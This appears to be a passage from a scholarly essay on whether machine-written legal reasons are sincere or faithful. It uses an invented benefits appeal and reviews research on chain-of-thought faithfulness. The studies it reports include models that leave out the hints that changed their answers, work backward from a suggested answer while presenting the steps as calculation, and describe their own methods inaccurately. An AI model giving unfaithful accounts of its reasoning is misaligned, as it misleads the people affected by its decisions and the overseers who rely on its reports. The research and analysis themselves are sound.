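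Alternatively, the office could ask a language model for a verdict followed by reasons. A language model produces text roughly a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Given Lane's file and the regulations, it first produces "Dismissed". It then generates the reasons as a continuation of text that already contains that verdict, so they will nearly always support dismissal. The same network produces both the verdict and the reasons, but it makes a fresh calculation for each word, and nothing guarantees that the reasons describe what led to the verdict.

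Or the office could ask the same language model to give its reasons before its verdict. The model would first write that Lane had fourteen days and took thirty. It would then calculate the verdict from text that includes those reasons, so they can affect the result. But the text also includes the three earlier appeals, which may have made dismissal so likely from the start that the model produced reasons to fit it.

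Each arrangement could send Lane the same letter, telling her that her appeal fails because she reported her move sixteen days late.

### An argument that sincerity does not apply

Someone might say that it makes no sense to call this letter sincere or insincere. The argument has three premises:

1. Sincerity is a match between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes.
2. The program that writes the reasons has no belief about what produced the verdict, and perhaps no beliefs at all.
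3. A norm binds only something that can obey or breach it.

Meliniotis defends the stronger version of the second premise. He uses "ChatGPT" as shorthand for any fully autonomous system that decides disputes, and writes that it "does not believe the reasons it gives". Following Ronald Dworkin, he thinks a decision has authority partly because its author can say in good faith that it is her best judgment of what justice requires. On his view, a machine cannot say this in good faith, even when it reaches the right answer.

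A lack of belief is not enough to show that the letter cannot be insincere. Under Schwartzman's definition, a speaker can be insincere without believing the opposite of what she says. For example, a witness is insincere if she swears that the car was red when she has no idea what color it was. The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater similarly argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's errors are "bullshit" rather than lies or hallucinations, using Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth.

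Schwartzman's category "neither sincere nor insincere" covers only speakers who did not intend to say what they said. So the argument also requires that the program not intend to say anything. This is plainly true of LIME, which only calculates a list of weights. Philosophers disagree about whether it is true of language models.

### What a language model might believe or assert

To identify lies by language models, researchers need some account of what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception by language models, defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. It acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and relies on working tests. Under one test, a model believes a statement if it predicts some body of text well and could not do so without having learned that the statement is true. For example,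 a model would believe that claimants have fourteen days if it completed thousands of benefits rulings correctly and could not do so without having learned the fourteen-day limit.

Some philosophers accept a thin kind of belief. Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having beliefs whenever doing so reliably predicts its behavior. Critics object that we can describe a thermostat this way too. A language model's answers can also change with the wording of a question, which makes it harder to say which answer reflects its belief.

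Even if the model has beliefs about the regulations, it may have none about its own verdict. It can produce a plausible account of how an official would have decided Lane's case because its training text contains a great deal about how human officials reach decisions, but none of that text is about the calculation that produced "Dismissed". A network might carry some usable information about its earlier steps, but the weaker version of the second premise is still much easier to defend than the stronger one.

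A person who asserts something vouches for believing it, and doesn't just produce a sentence. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out the absurdity of saying that something is so while denying that one believes it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but it is absurd to say because the speaker vouches for a belief and then denies having it. A judge who wrote "The notice was invalid, but I don't believe that it was" would baffle her readers for the same reason.

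*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on sentences like Moore's, built from two hundred simple statements. The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was instead described as reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence as well as to its wording.

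The models were less consistent about how Robin's words related to her beliefs. In one situation, Robin had good evidence for a statement but believed the opposite. When asked what she could say, the models had her assert what she believed and ignore the evidence. But when they were given Moore's sentence and had to work out who might have said it, they included a speaker in this same situation. Some models mentioned Moore by name in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

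That is some reason to doubt that a model vouches for anything when it writes "because". But the experiment tested the models' judgments about Robin, not whether their own statements matched their beliefs. And people can assert things without being able to explain what assertion requires.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that language models cannot perform speech acts because they lack the necessary agency. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, by comparison with children still learning to assert things. A model can at least do something roughly like misspeaking. Suppose the office runs the model on Lane's file a hundred times, and it writes that she reported her move "late" ninety-nine times and "early" once. The single "early" looks like a slip, because the software sometimes picks an improbable word. The model is set up to write "late", and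 being set up to say something is part of what we mean by intending to say it, though probably not all of it.

The third premise is sound, but it excuses only the machine. A parking sign with the wrong hours breaches no duty, yet it misleads drivers, who can reasonably blame the city that put it up. Likewise, the letter to Lane can be false or misleading even if no program was capable of sincerity. Whether the people who sent it are responsible for that is a separate question.

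### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen call the explanations from programs like LIME "insincere-by-design". They argue that these programs are presented as giving the actual reasons for a decision but produce a rationalization.

Their main example is an imaginary law school that uses software to choose its students. The school has data on 150 past students, including college grades and scores on the law school admission test. A simple formula, equivalent to a straight line on a graph of grades against scores, misclassifies nine of them. A small neural network, which draws a curve instead, misclassifies six. The school adopts the network. When a rejected applicant asks why, an explaining program draws a straight line that closely follows the curve near her position on the graph.

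The line works well where it nearly touches the curve, around a test score of 165 and a grade average of 3.6. Elsewhere it can be badly wrong. For an applicant with a test score of 175, it implies that a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. It would also admit an applicant with a score of 170 whom the network rejected. To explain her rejection, the program has to draw a different line, which would admit some of the applicants whose rejection the first line explained. If the applicants compare letters, they will discover that the school has not applied either rule to everyone.

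Babic and Cohen compare the explaining program to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why a judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he had not. The reason is respectable, but the clerk does not know whether it influenced the judge. If everyone granted parole had happened to wear a blue T-shirt, an explaining program could just as easily have given that as the reason.

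The comparison with the clerk attributes to LIME an intention that it lacks. The clerk is insincere because he means to tell the prisoner why the judge ruled against him but does not believe what he says. Babic and Cohen say in a footnote that they do not ascribe personhood to LIME, and by Schwartzman's definition its output is neither sincere nor insincere. But his examples of such statements are slips of the tongue, which are accidental and which a speaker would correct on noticing them. LIME's errors result from its method, and the school has decided to send them out.

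The charge of insincerity therefore fits the school better than the program, and whether it holds depends on what the school writes. Babic and Cohen suggest a truthful explanation, in which the school says that a simple approximation of its model gives roughly this formula, but that it did not use this formula. This gives the applicant no false belief about the decision. If the school knows this but writes only "we rejected you because your test score was too low", it misleads her.

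Babic and Cohen also argue that software designers lack an excuse often made for judges. If people often cannot know their true motives, it is unfair to demand that judges report them, but the law school could have used a formula simple enough to publish. In one of their examples, the formula divides the test score by 100, divides the grade average by 2, and admits anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. An applicant with 175 and 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. A rejected applicant can see exactly what decided her case without anyone having to attribute beliefs to the formula. Simple formulas are sometimes less accurate, so Babic and Cohen would not require them everywhere, though they tentatively favor banning opaque models in some decisions where procedural justice is at stake.

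### The syntax monster

A machine whose verdicts can rest only on correlations may have no reasons of the right kind to report. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues this in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can calculate what ink marks a human judge would have left on the page. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict the judge's opinion word for word from patterns in earlier texts. In each case, people make the creature a judge.

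If the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain strings of letters tend to follow certain others. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could leave "with a chuckle and impunity", because he asked for a justification and got a different kind of explanation. An economist's market forecast would not have this problem, since forecasts rest on correlations anyway. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that AI judges would share the monster's defect however accurate they became, because all AI of the relevant kind works by correlation.

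The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its decision, and he deliberately does not require it to explain why it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that anybody could attach a good argument to the monster's order afterward, but the order would still be based on letter patterns. He adds that when the law permits more than one result, as it often does, the losing party has reason to accept the court's choice partly because the court made it by weighing reasons. The losing party has no such reason to accept the monster's choice.

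Another objection is that a human judge's decision also comes from the activity of brain cells, which justifies nothing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that brain cells correspond to the electric currents in a computer, not to its statistical reasoning, and that human judges reason at a higher level, using rules and values. He finds juries more troublesome because they give no reasons. He suggests that juries may decide only questions of fact, or that each juror has a proper reason even if the jury as a whole does not, but he is not sure that either reply succeeds.

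Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard is low enough for human judges to meet easily. Even a judge who applies a rule mechanically passes, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least an attempt to justify the result. He must then explain why a language model does not also pass when it writes out the fourteen-day rule, compares it with Lane's thirty days and dismisses her appeal. He is willing to assume that machines understand language and may become conscious, but he answers that the model only predicts what people would regard as the right ruling. That description is incomplete, because developers also train language models by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as computer code that runs correctly. And if "it only correlates" is a fair summary of a model that works through a rule, he needs to show why "it's only brain cells" is an unfair summary of a judge. He relies on a consensus that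 mental processes are not reducible to brain activity while a computer's processes are reducible to its circuits, but a defender of AI judges would dispute the claim about computers.

Officials might test whether the rule made a difference by changing the fourteen days to forty-five in the text they give the model and seeing whether the verdict flips. This test cannot show whether a machine follows a rule or predicts people who do. The syntax monster's verdict would flip too, since a human judge would rule differently under a different rule. But the test can show whether Lane would have won by proving that she reported her move in time, which matters more to her.

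Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is most convincing when applied to the predictive model, which processes Lane's file as a row of numbers. The regulation influences the model's calculation only through its effect on past rulings.

### Must the reasons be the decider's own?

Two pairs of legal scholars disagree about whether a public authority owes people its actual reasons. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that it does, and that officials who rely on a model nobody can understand fail to provide those reasons. If the office instead explained how engineers built and tested the model, they say, it would be like an official who denies someone a benefit and, when the person asks why, describes only how she got her job and how careful she is to avoid bias. Her answer does not explain the decision, even if it shows that she is fit to make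 it.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also answer the claim that human minds are just as inscrutable as opaque models. Officials are legally expected to give their motivating reasons, not a biochemical history of their decisions. Someone who refuses cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk can state that motivating reason without knowing anything about her brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi conclude that people are not black boxes in this respect. They insist that a model's opacity is a drawback, but they do not want to ban opaque models, since accuracy and speed may outweigh it.

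In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) reply that the quality of the justifying reasons matters, "and only that". This resembles Golding's view that a decision is only as justifiable as its reasoning. They think an official's private motivation is hidden anyway and may be unrelated to the decision's legal justification. If any motivation matters, they think it is the institution's. On their account, an official who explains a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons, and they see no ground for objecting to software that does this as well as a person does.

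Sarid and Ben-Zvi are too confident that people know their own reasons. The federal judges who decided the mock appeal may not have known that the general's identity affected their decision. Slosser and Olsen cite this kind of failing as a point in favor of machines, because people tend to invent explanations for their behavior after the fact.

But institutions can also hide their motives, as the Commerce Department apparently did in the census case. Suppose the benefits office had bought its model to cut spending and set the cut-off to dismiss a fixed share of appeals. Each letter might still contain a sound legal ground. If all that matters is whether that ground is sound, Lane has no basis for objecting to the quota.

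Good individual reasons can also conceal a bad pattern. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a proper reason for a longer sentence, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. An appeals court reading one opinion at a time would find nothing wrong.

Knowing a program's real reasons is not enough to justify trusting it either. Babic and colleagues describe a program for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances of getting one if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should trust this program, even though everyone could see exactly how it works.

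Babic and Cohen, who helped devise that example, had earlier made the charge of insincerity. With Julian Savulescu, they now argue that people are entitled to a justification for an automated decision but not to an explanation of it. They accept a justification produced after the decision because it "does not promise motivating reasons". An appeals court similarly reviews a trial judge's stated grounds without asking what moved her. The three also require the justification to cover the overall distribution of benefits and harms, which would expose the judge who is harsher to Black defendants. However, they doubt that a machine should produce the justification, since facts alone cannot determine which moral principle to apply. That worry has less force in Lane's case, where the regulation supplies the principle, than in a case where someone must decide what counts as "good cause".

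### What the letter to Lane claims

According to the letter, Lane's appeal fails because she reported her move late. If this means that reporting late is enough for the appeal to fail, it is true under the regulations, regardless of which program wrote the letter or what produced the verdict.

If a language model wrote the letter, officials could test this claim for something like sincerity. They could give the model the same facts in a new session, without a verdict, and ask whether the late report defeats the appeal. If it consistently answers yes, the claim matches what the model otherwise treats as true. If it consistently answers no, but argues yes whenever "Dismissed" comes first, it behaves much like a judge who signs an argument she rejects.

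Read as a claim of motive, the letter may be false. A predictive model does not treat any fact as a reason, so it has no motivating reason in the strict sense. At most, the letter could correctly state the cause of the verdict. To check this, officials can change one fact in Lane's file at a time and run the model again. Suppose they get these results:

| Change to Lane's file | Estimated chance that a tribunal would allow the appeal | Verdict |
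|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Dismissed |
| She reported the move on day ten | 34% | Dismissed |
| She had brought no earlier appeals | 62% | Allowed |

The late report made little difference, and the earlier appeals decided the case. LIME might well list the earlier appeals as the most important factor. That would be accurate, but it would not justify the decision to Lane, because the law does not allow the office to hold earlier appeals against her. If the office has set the program to list only lawful factors, it will cite the late report, which legally justifies dismissal but had little effect on the decision.

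An explanation produced separately from a decision can still be right about why the decision was made. The explaining program might pick a lawful factor that did decide the case. A language model that gives its verdict first might then cite the fact that made the difference. If it gives its reasons first, they could influence the verdict, but the order doesn't prove that they did.

The office could write a more honest letter, saying that reporting a move late is enough to defeat the appeal, that a statistical model made the decision, and that nobody has checked whether the late report affected the result. Lane would probably find this unsatisfactory, but she would know what to ask next. With the original letter, she might spend her next appeal proving that she had telephoned the office on the tenth day. The officials would correct her file, the model would return 34 percent, and she would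 lose again without learning that her earlier appeals had counted against her.

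## Testing whether a machine's stated reasons match its verdict

The letter to Dora Lane gave her late report as the reason she lost, but changing the facts in her file one at a time showed that her earlier appeals had decided the case. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a system's stated reasons match the factors that determined its output. The letter was unfaithful, and the test showed this without establishing whether the program believed anything.

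A judge's reasons can also be sincere but unfaithful. This is hard to test in a single judge because she cannot forget a case and decide it again on different facts, but a program can decide Lane's appeal a thousand times, each time from scratch.

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its verdict. They can change a fact in the input, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact. They can delete or alter the written reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. They can also compare the stated reasons with the model's internal computation.

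### Two hundred appeals

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to decide appeals and write the letters. Officials take 200 files from people who had never appealed before, add three earlier appeals to each, and change nothing else. The law makes earlier appeals irrelevant, but 30 verdicts flip from "allowed" to "dismissed". Of those 30 new letters, 6 mention the earlier appeals. The other 24, or 80 percent, leave them out and cite something lawful, such as a late report.

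This is good evidence that people who lost because of their earlier appeals would usually not have learned why from the letter. It is not evidence about other details, such as a claimant's age or spelling. It also leaves out the 170 files whose verdicts stayed the same, though the earlier appeals may have brought some of them close to dismissal.

Some of the flips may be due to chance, because the software picks words partly at random, so the officials should also run the unedited files twice. If 10 of the 200 verdicts flip without any edit, the earlier appeals probably account for only about 20 of the 30 flips. If the 6 letters that mention those appeals are all among the 20, the unreported share is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. Even if the appeals caused all 30 flips, the sample is small, and the true unreported share could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent.

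Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as reporting an influence. For example, a letter might mention the claimant's three earlier appeals but falsely say that they made no difference.

The percentage alone is a poor guide to how many people the system wrongs. Suppose the office switches to a model whose verdict flips in 2 of the 200 files, and neither letter mentions the earlier appeals. The unreported share rises to 100 percent, but the number of people affected by a hidden influence falls from 24 to 2. An office that publishes either number should publish both.

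The 24 letters rejected appeals that the model had allowed, with the same late report, when the file listed no earlier appeals. Unless the law permits either result, one of the two verdicts in each case was wrong. The 80 percent figure does not directly show that the letters gave bad legal grounds, since a late report may be enough to defeat an appeal. Nor does it show that anyone meant to hide anything.

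### Hints that models used and did not mention

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

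Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key obtained without permission. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. In 69.7 percent of those cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

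The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal. Models acknowledged the illicit answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but the claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 percent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly double its score in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between experiments, and that the new test had a looser standard for acknowledgment. A second method of grading the same 10,276 answers gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent rather than 69.7. A faithfulness rate is therefore not a fixed trait of a model, because it also depends on the hints and the grading rule.

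For someone in Lane's position, the most important part of Young's study compares the chain of thought with the final answer. Using a rougher method, counting telltale words such as "professor", Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers.

| Model | Hint appears in the chain of thought | Hint appears in the final answer |
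|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| **Seed-1.6-Flash** | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale** | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt told the models to select an answer without asking them to defend it, so little is hidden when a short reply leaves out the professor. But if the benefits office sends Lane only the final text and discards the chain of thought, it may lose the only record of the real influence.

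Hint tests are also limited because they can only detect unfaithful reasoning when the hint changes the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hints change better models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

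### Ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen leading models of the time without using hints. They asked the models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself.

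Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether India's Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered yes for the same reason. Instead, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

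The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to every question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model got one version right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other and its errors fitted a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with about 13 percent of pairs unfaithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, did best, with two unfaithful pairs.

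The problem with the two answers about the river is visible only when someone reads them together, because each looks acceptable alone. The same is true of the imaginary judge's decisions, which cite a lack of remorse only against Black defendants.

Arcuschin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the wording of a question changed which facts a model recalled, and that the model then reasoned faithfully from those facts. But they found signs of the lean toward yes or no in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which is some evidence against that explanation. They also warn that consistent answers are necessary for faithful reasoning but do not prove it, because a model could answer both questions correctly without having used the reasoning it stated.

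In tests like these, someone must first think of the factor to vary. The officials in the invented example suspected the earlier appeals, but they might never have thought of the claimant's spelling. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such factors in hiring, lending and university admissions. The search reports factors that significantly change a model's decisions but are mostly missing from its written reasoning.

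### Deleting the reasoning

A chain of thought may have no effect on the verdict that follows it. To test this, researchers cut the text short, plant a mistake in it, or remove a step, then have the model answer again. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal by task.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a version of the test to sixteen newer models, using arithmetic problems and short texts whose sentiment the models had to judge. It removed one sentence of reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". For some models trained specifically to reason, the answer changed much more often.

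If deleting a sentence from a model's stated reasons leaves its verdict unchanged, that alone doesn't show the sentence was decorative. Most readers would reach the same conclusion if one sentence were deleted from a sound judicial opinion, because they could fill in the missing step, and a model may do the same. A changed verdict is more informative. If deleting the sentence about the fourteen-day limit changes the verdict from "dismissed" to "allowed", that sentence probably affected the verdict.

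Researchers can also make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, so that it cannot supply the step from memory when the text omits it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that results from this method and from editing the text are related but not interchangeable. It also warns that training a model to score better on one test of faithfulness may not improve its score on another.

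### Looking inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it said it had done so. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

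The schoolbook method proves that the answer is 95, so the reply would be a good explanation of why 95 is correct. But the researchers asked how the model had reached 95, and the reply's account of that was false. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way.

The researchers also gave the model a problem it could not work out, involving the cosine of 23,423, and told it that a person had already found a particular answer. The model worked backward from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it, then presented the step as a calculation. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps changed to match. Critics accuse judges of something close to this, choosing the winner first and finding reasons afterward. On an easier problem, which needed the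 square root of 64, the same model did calculate the root as it said, and a misleading suggestion did not change the result.

The method gave its inventors satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They used it to study a simplified copy of the model, so they confirmed their main findings by suppressing parts of the original model and watching the output change. Courts could not yet demand such an analysis for every ruling.

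Simpler tools for reading a model's internal activity have proved less useful than researchers hoped. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of odd model behavior, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the causes. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another AI to predict which edits would change a model's behavior. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected the relevant concepts but almost never showed which one had caused the behavior.

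### Explanations that help predict the next case

A lawyer reads a judge's opinions partly to predict how she will rule next time. Mayne and colleagues turned this into a test of faithfulness. They gave eighteen models short descriptions of, say, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the patient had heart disease, with an explanation. A second model then had to guess what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

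(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model guesses right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Every model's explanations improved the second model's guesses, but even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong guesses uncorrected.

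Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every guesser to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

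Models also explained themselves slightly better than other models explained them. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. That is possible, but the advantage is small, and the same tendencies may shape both a model's answers and its explanations. The explanations would then help predict future answers even if the model had no access to its own workings.

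Training may improve such self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would have changed their own answer, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompts not used in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behavior, which is closer to what a court needs, gave weaker and mixed results. An office that runs its own model doesn't need the prediction, because it can make the edit and see whether the answer changes, but Lane can do this only if the office lets her.

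### Citing a law and applying it

Most of these experiments used trivia, arithmetic or medical records. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked whether a legal verdict depends on the law the model cites for it. They tested seven open-weight models, mostly small ones. In one task, a model read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and decided whether they showed a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, on private and family life. It then read the same facts and answered the same question for Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

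The models nearly always named the article in question, which is unsurprising because the prompt told them to name their authority. Their verdicts differed between the two articles in only 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model. Some of that difference was noise, since rewording the question alone flipped 14 to 23 percent of verdicts in the models the researchers checked.

An unchanged verdict is not always a failure, because the same facts may violate neither article. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases in which the correct answers differed. In a task where models judged whether a confidentiality agreement imposed a particular obligation, twelve cases per model met this condition. The verdict should have changed in all of them, but it changed in only half to two thirds. That is a poor result, but twelve cases give only a rough estimate, and a model that misunderstood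 the clause would fail in the same way as one that ignored it.

Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and found that models changed their choice of legal rule at most 22 percent of the time. But they left the surrounding text unchanged, and a good lawyer would probably choose the same rule from that text without knowing the precedent's name. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this.

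In a more natural test, lawyers working on *JPO* (2026), a model that predicts criminal judgments, took 500 cases and edited one fact that should change the outcome, such as the quantity of drugs. They then checked whether the model's charge, sentence or cited provision changed in the direction the law requires. The project also traced some unfaithful reasons to the explanations used to train the model. A second model that had already seen the correct judgment wrote these explanations, and in early experiments it worked backward from the result. When the researchers made the second model reason forward from the facts, the trained model responded to such edits much more consistently.

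### A true reason that does not help

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and still lead someone to fix the wrong thing. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more savings than the rules allow and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model, given the rules and the application, correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit. The family spends down its savings, applies again, and is rejected because it owns the home.

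When several sets of facts would each be enough for denial, an explanation shows the applicant a way to succeed only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each set. Here the two sets are the savings and the house, so the explanation must cite both. Arunkumar V tested whether twenty models' explanations did this on simplified versions of real eligibility and computer-security rules. Where several independent rules could apply, 17,859 explanations fully stated at least one true reason, but in 37 percent of those the person could not succeed by changing only the facts cited. The strongest current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts to show a way to succeed in 92 to 99 percent of such denials. Many of the weaker models improved when asked to list every rule that applied.

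In the same example, changing one fact at a time can mislead officials. The verdict stays the same whether they remove only the family's excess savings or only the house. They might conclude that neither fact mattered, although each was enough by itself to produce the verdict. To catch this, they must also remove both facts together.

### The mock appeal, with a machine on the bench

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o the same mock appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. They again varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students. The judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none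 worked. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes a public lecture from April 2026 in which Posner described a follow-up. The issue in the new case was which jurisdiction's law applied. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of law or fact, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and made no such mistakes.

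These are two kinds of case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Indifference to one general also doesn't show that models ignore emotional appeals. A brief in an international appeal is much drier than a defendant's plea to a jury. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studies bias and persuasion among language models that play jurors, using 500 invented criminal cases in which defendants plead for sympathy, justify themselves or express remorse.

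For the two factors in the mock appeal, a machine that follows precedent more closely may also give truer reasons. If GPT-4o wrote about the precedent and left out the defendant, as the federal judges did, its account would match what influenced its verdicts much better than theirs did.

But the experiment varied only two factors, and a model's verdict can depend on things no judge would think of, such as the order in which a question names two places. Posner said in the lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also pointed out that they learn from the formal reasoning in published opinions, which he calls the official story of law and which may leave out what actually moved the judges. A model trained on that story will tend to write that precedent required the result whether or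 not it did. GPT-4o may often have been right when it wrote this, but it could have learned to do so from judges who had decided for other reasons.

Following precedent is different from reporting one's reasons accurately. A judge who upheld the Serbian general's conviction and wrote that she would have freed a more repentant man would be a bad formalist, but her opinion would be more faithful than any the federal judges wrote. To find out whether GPT-4o's reasons were faithful, researchers would have to test its opinions the way the benefits officials tested their letters. They would vary the precedent, the defendant and many details that nobody suspects of affecting the verdict, then count how many opinions mentioned the cause when the verdict changed.

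## Who can answer for reasons they did not write

Even if tests showed that a machine's stated reasons matched its verdicts, the person who lost would have nobody to argue with. *Judicial Accountability* (Bernstein, 2025) describes accountability as an exchange in which officials justify their decisions to people who can evaluate, influence or override them. A program can print a justification, but unlike a person who signs one, it has no reputation or office to lose if the justification is bad. Judges have long signed text that other people wrote, and appeals courts have had to decide when to treat that text as the judge's own.

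The most common example is a law clerk's draft, which bothers few lawyers. The judge normally tells the clerk who wins and why, the clerk has no stake in the result, and the judge edits the draft before signing it. Appeals courts have been more critical of drafts written by the winning side's lawyer.

### Findings written by the winning side

In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, needed someone to run its recreation programs. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants. The four men on the hiring committee chose a 24-year-old man who had just finished college, and the one woman voted for Anderson. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings of fact consistent with it. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and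 the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from it.

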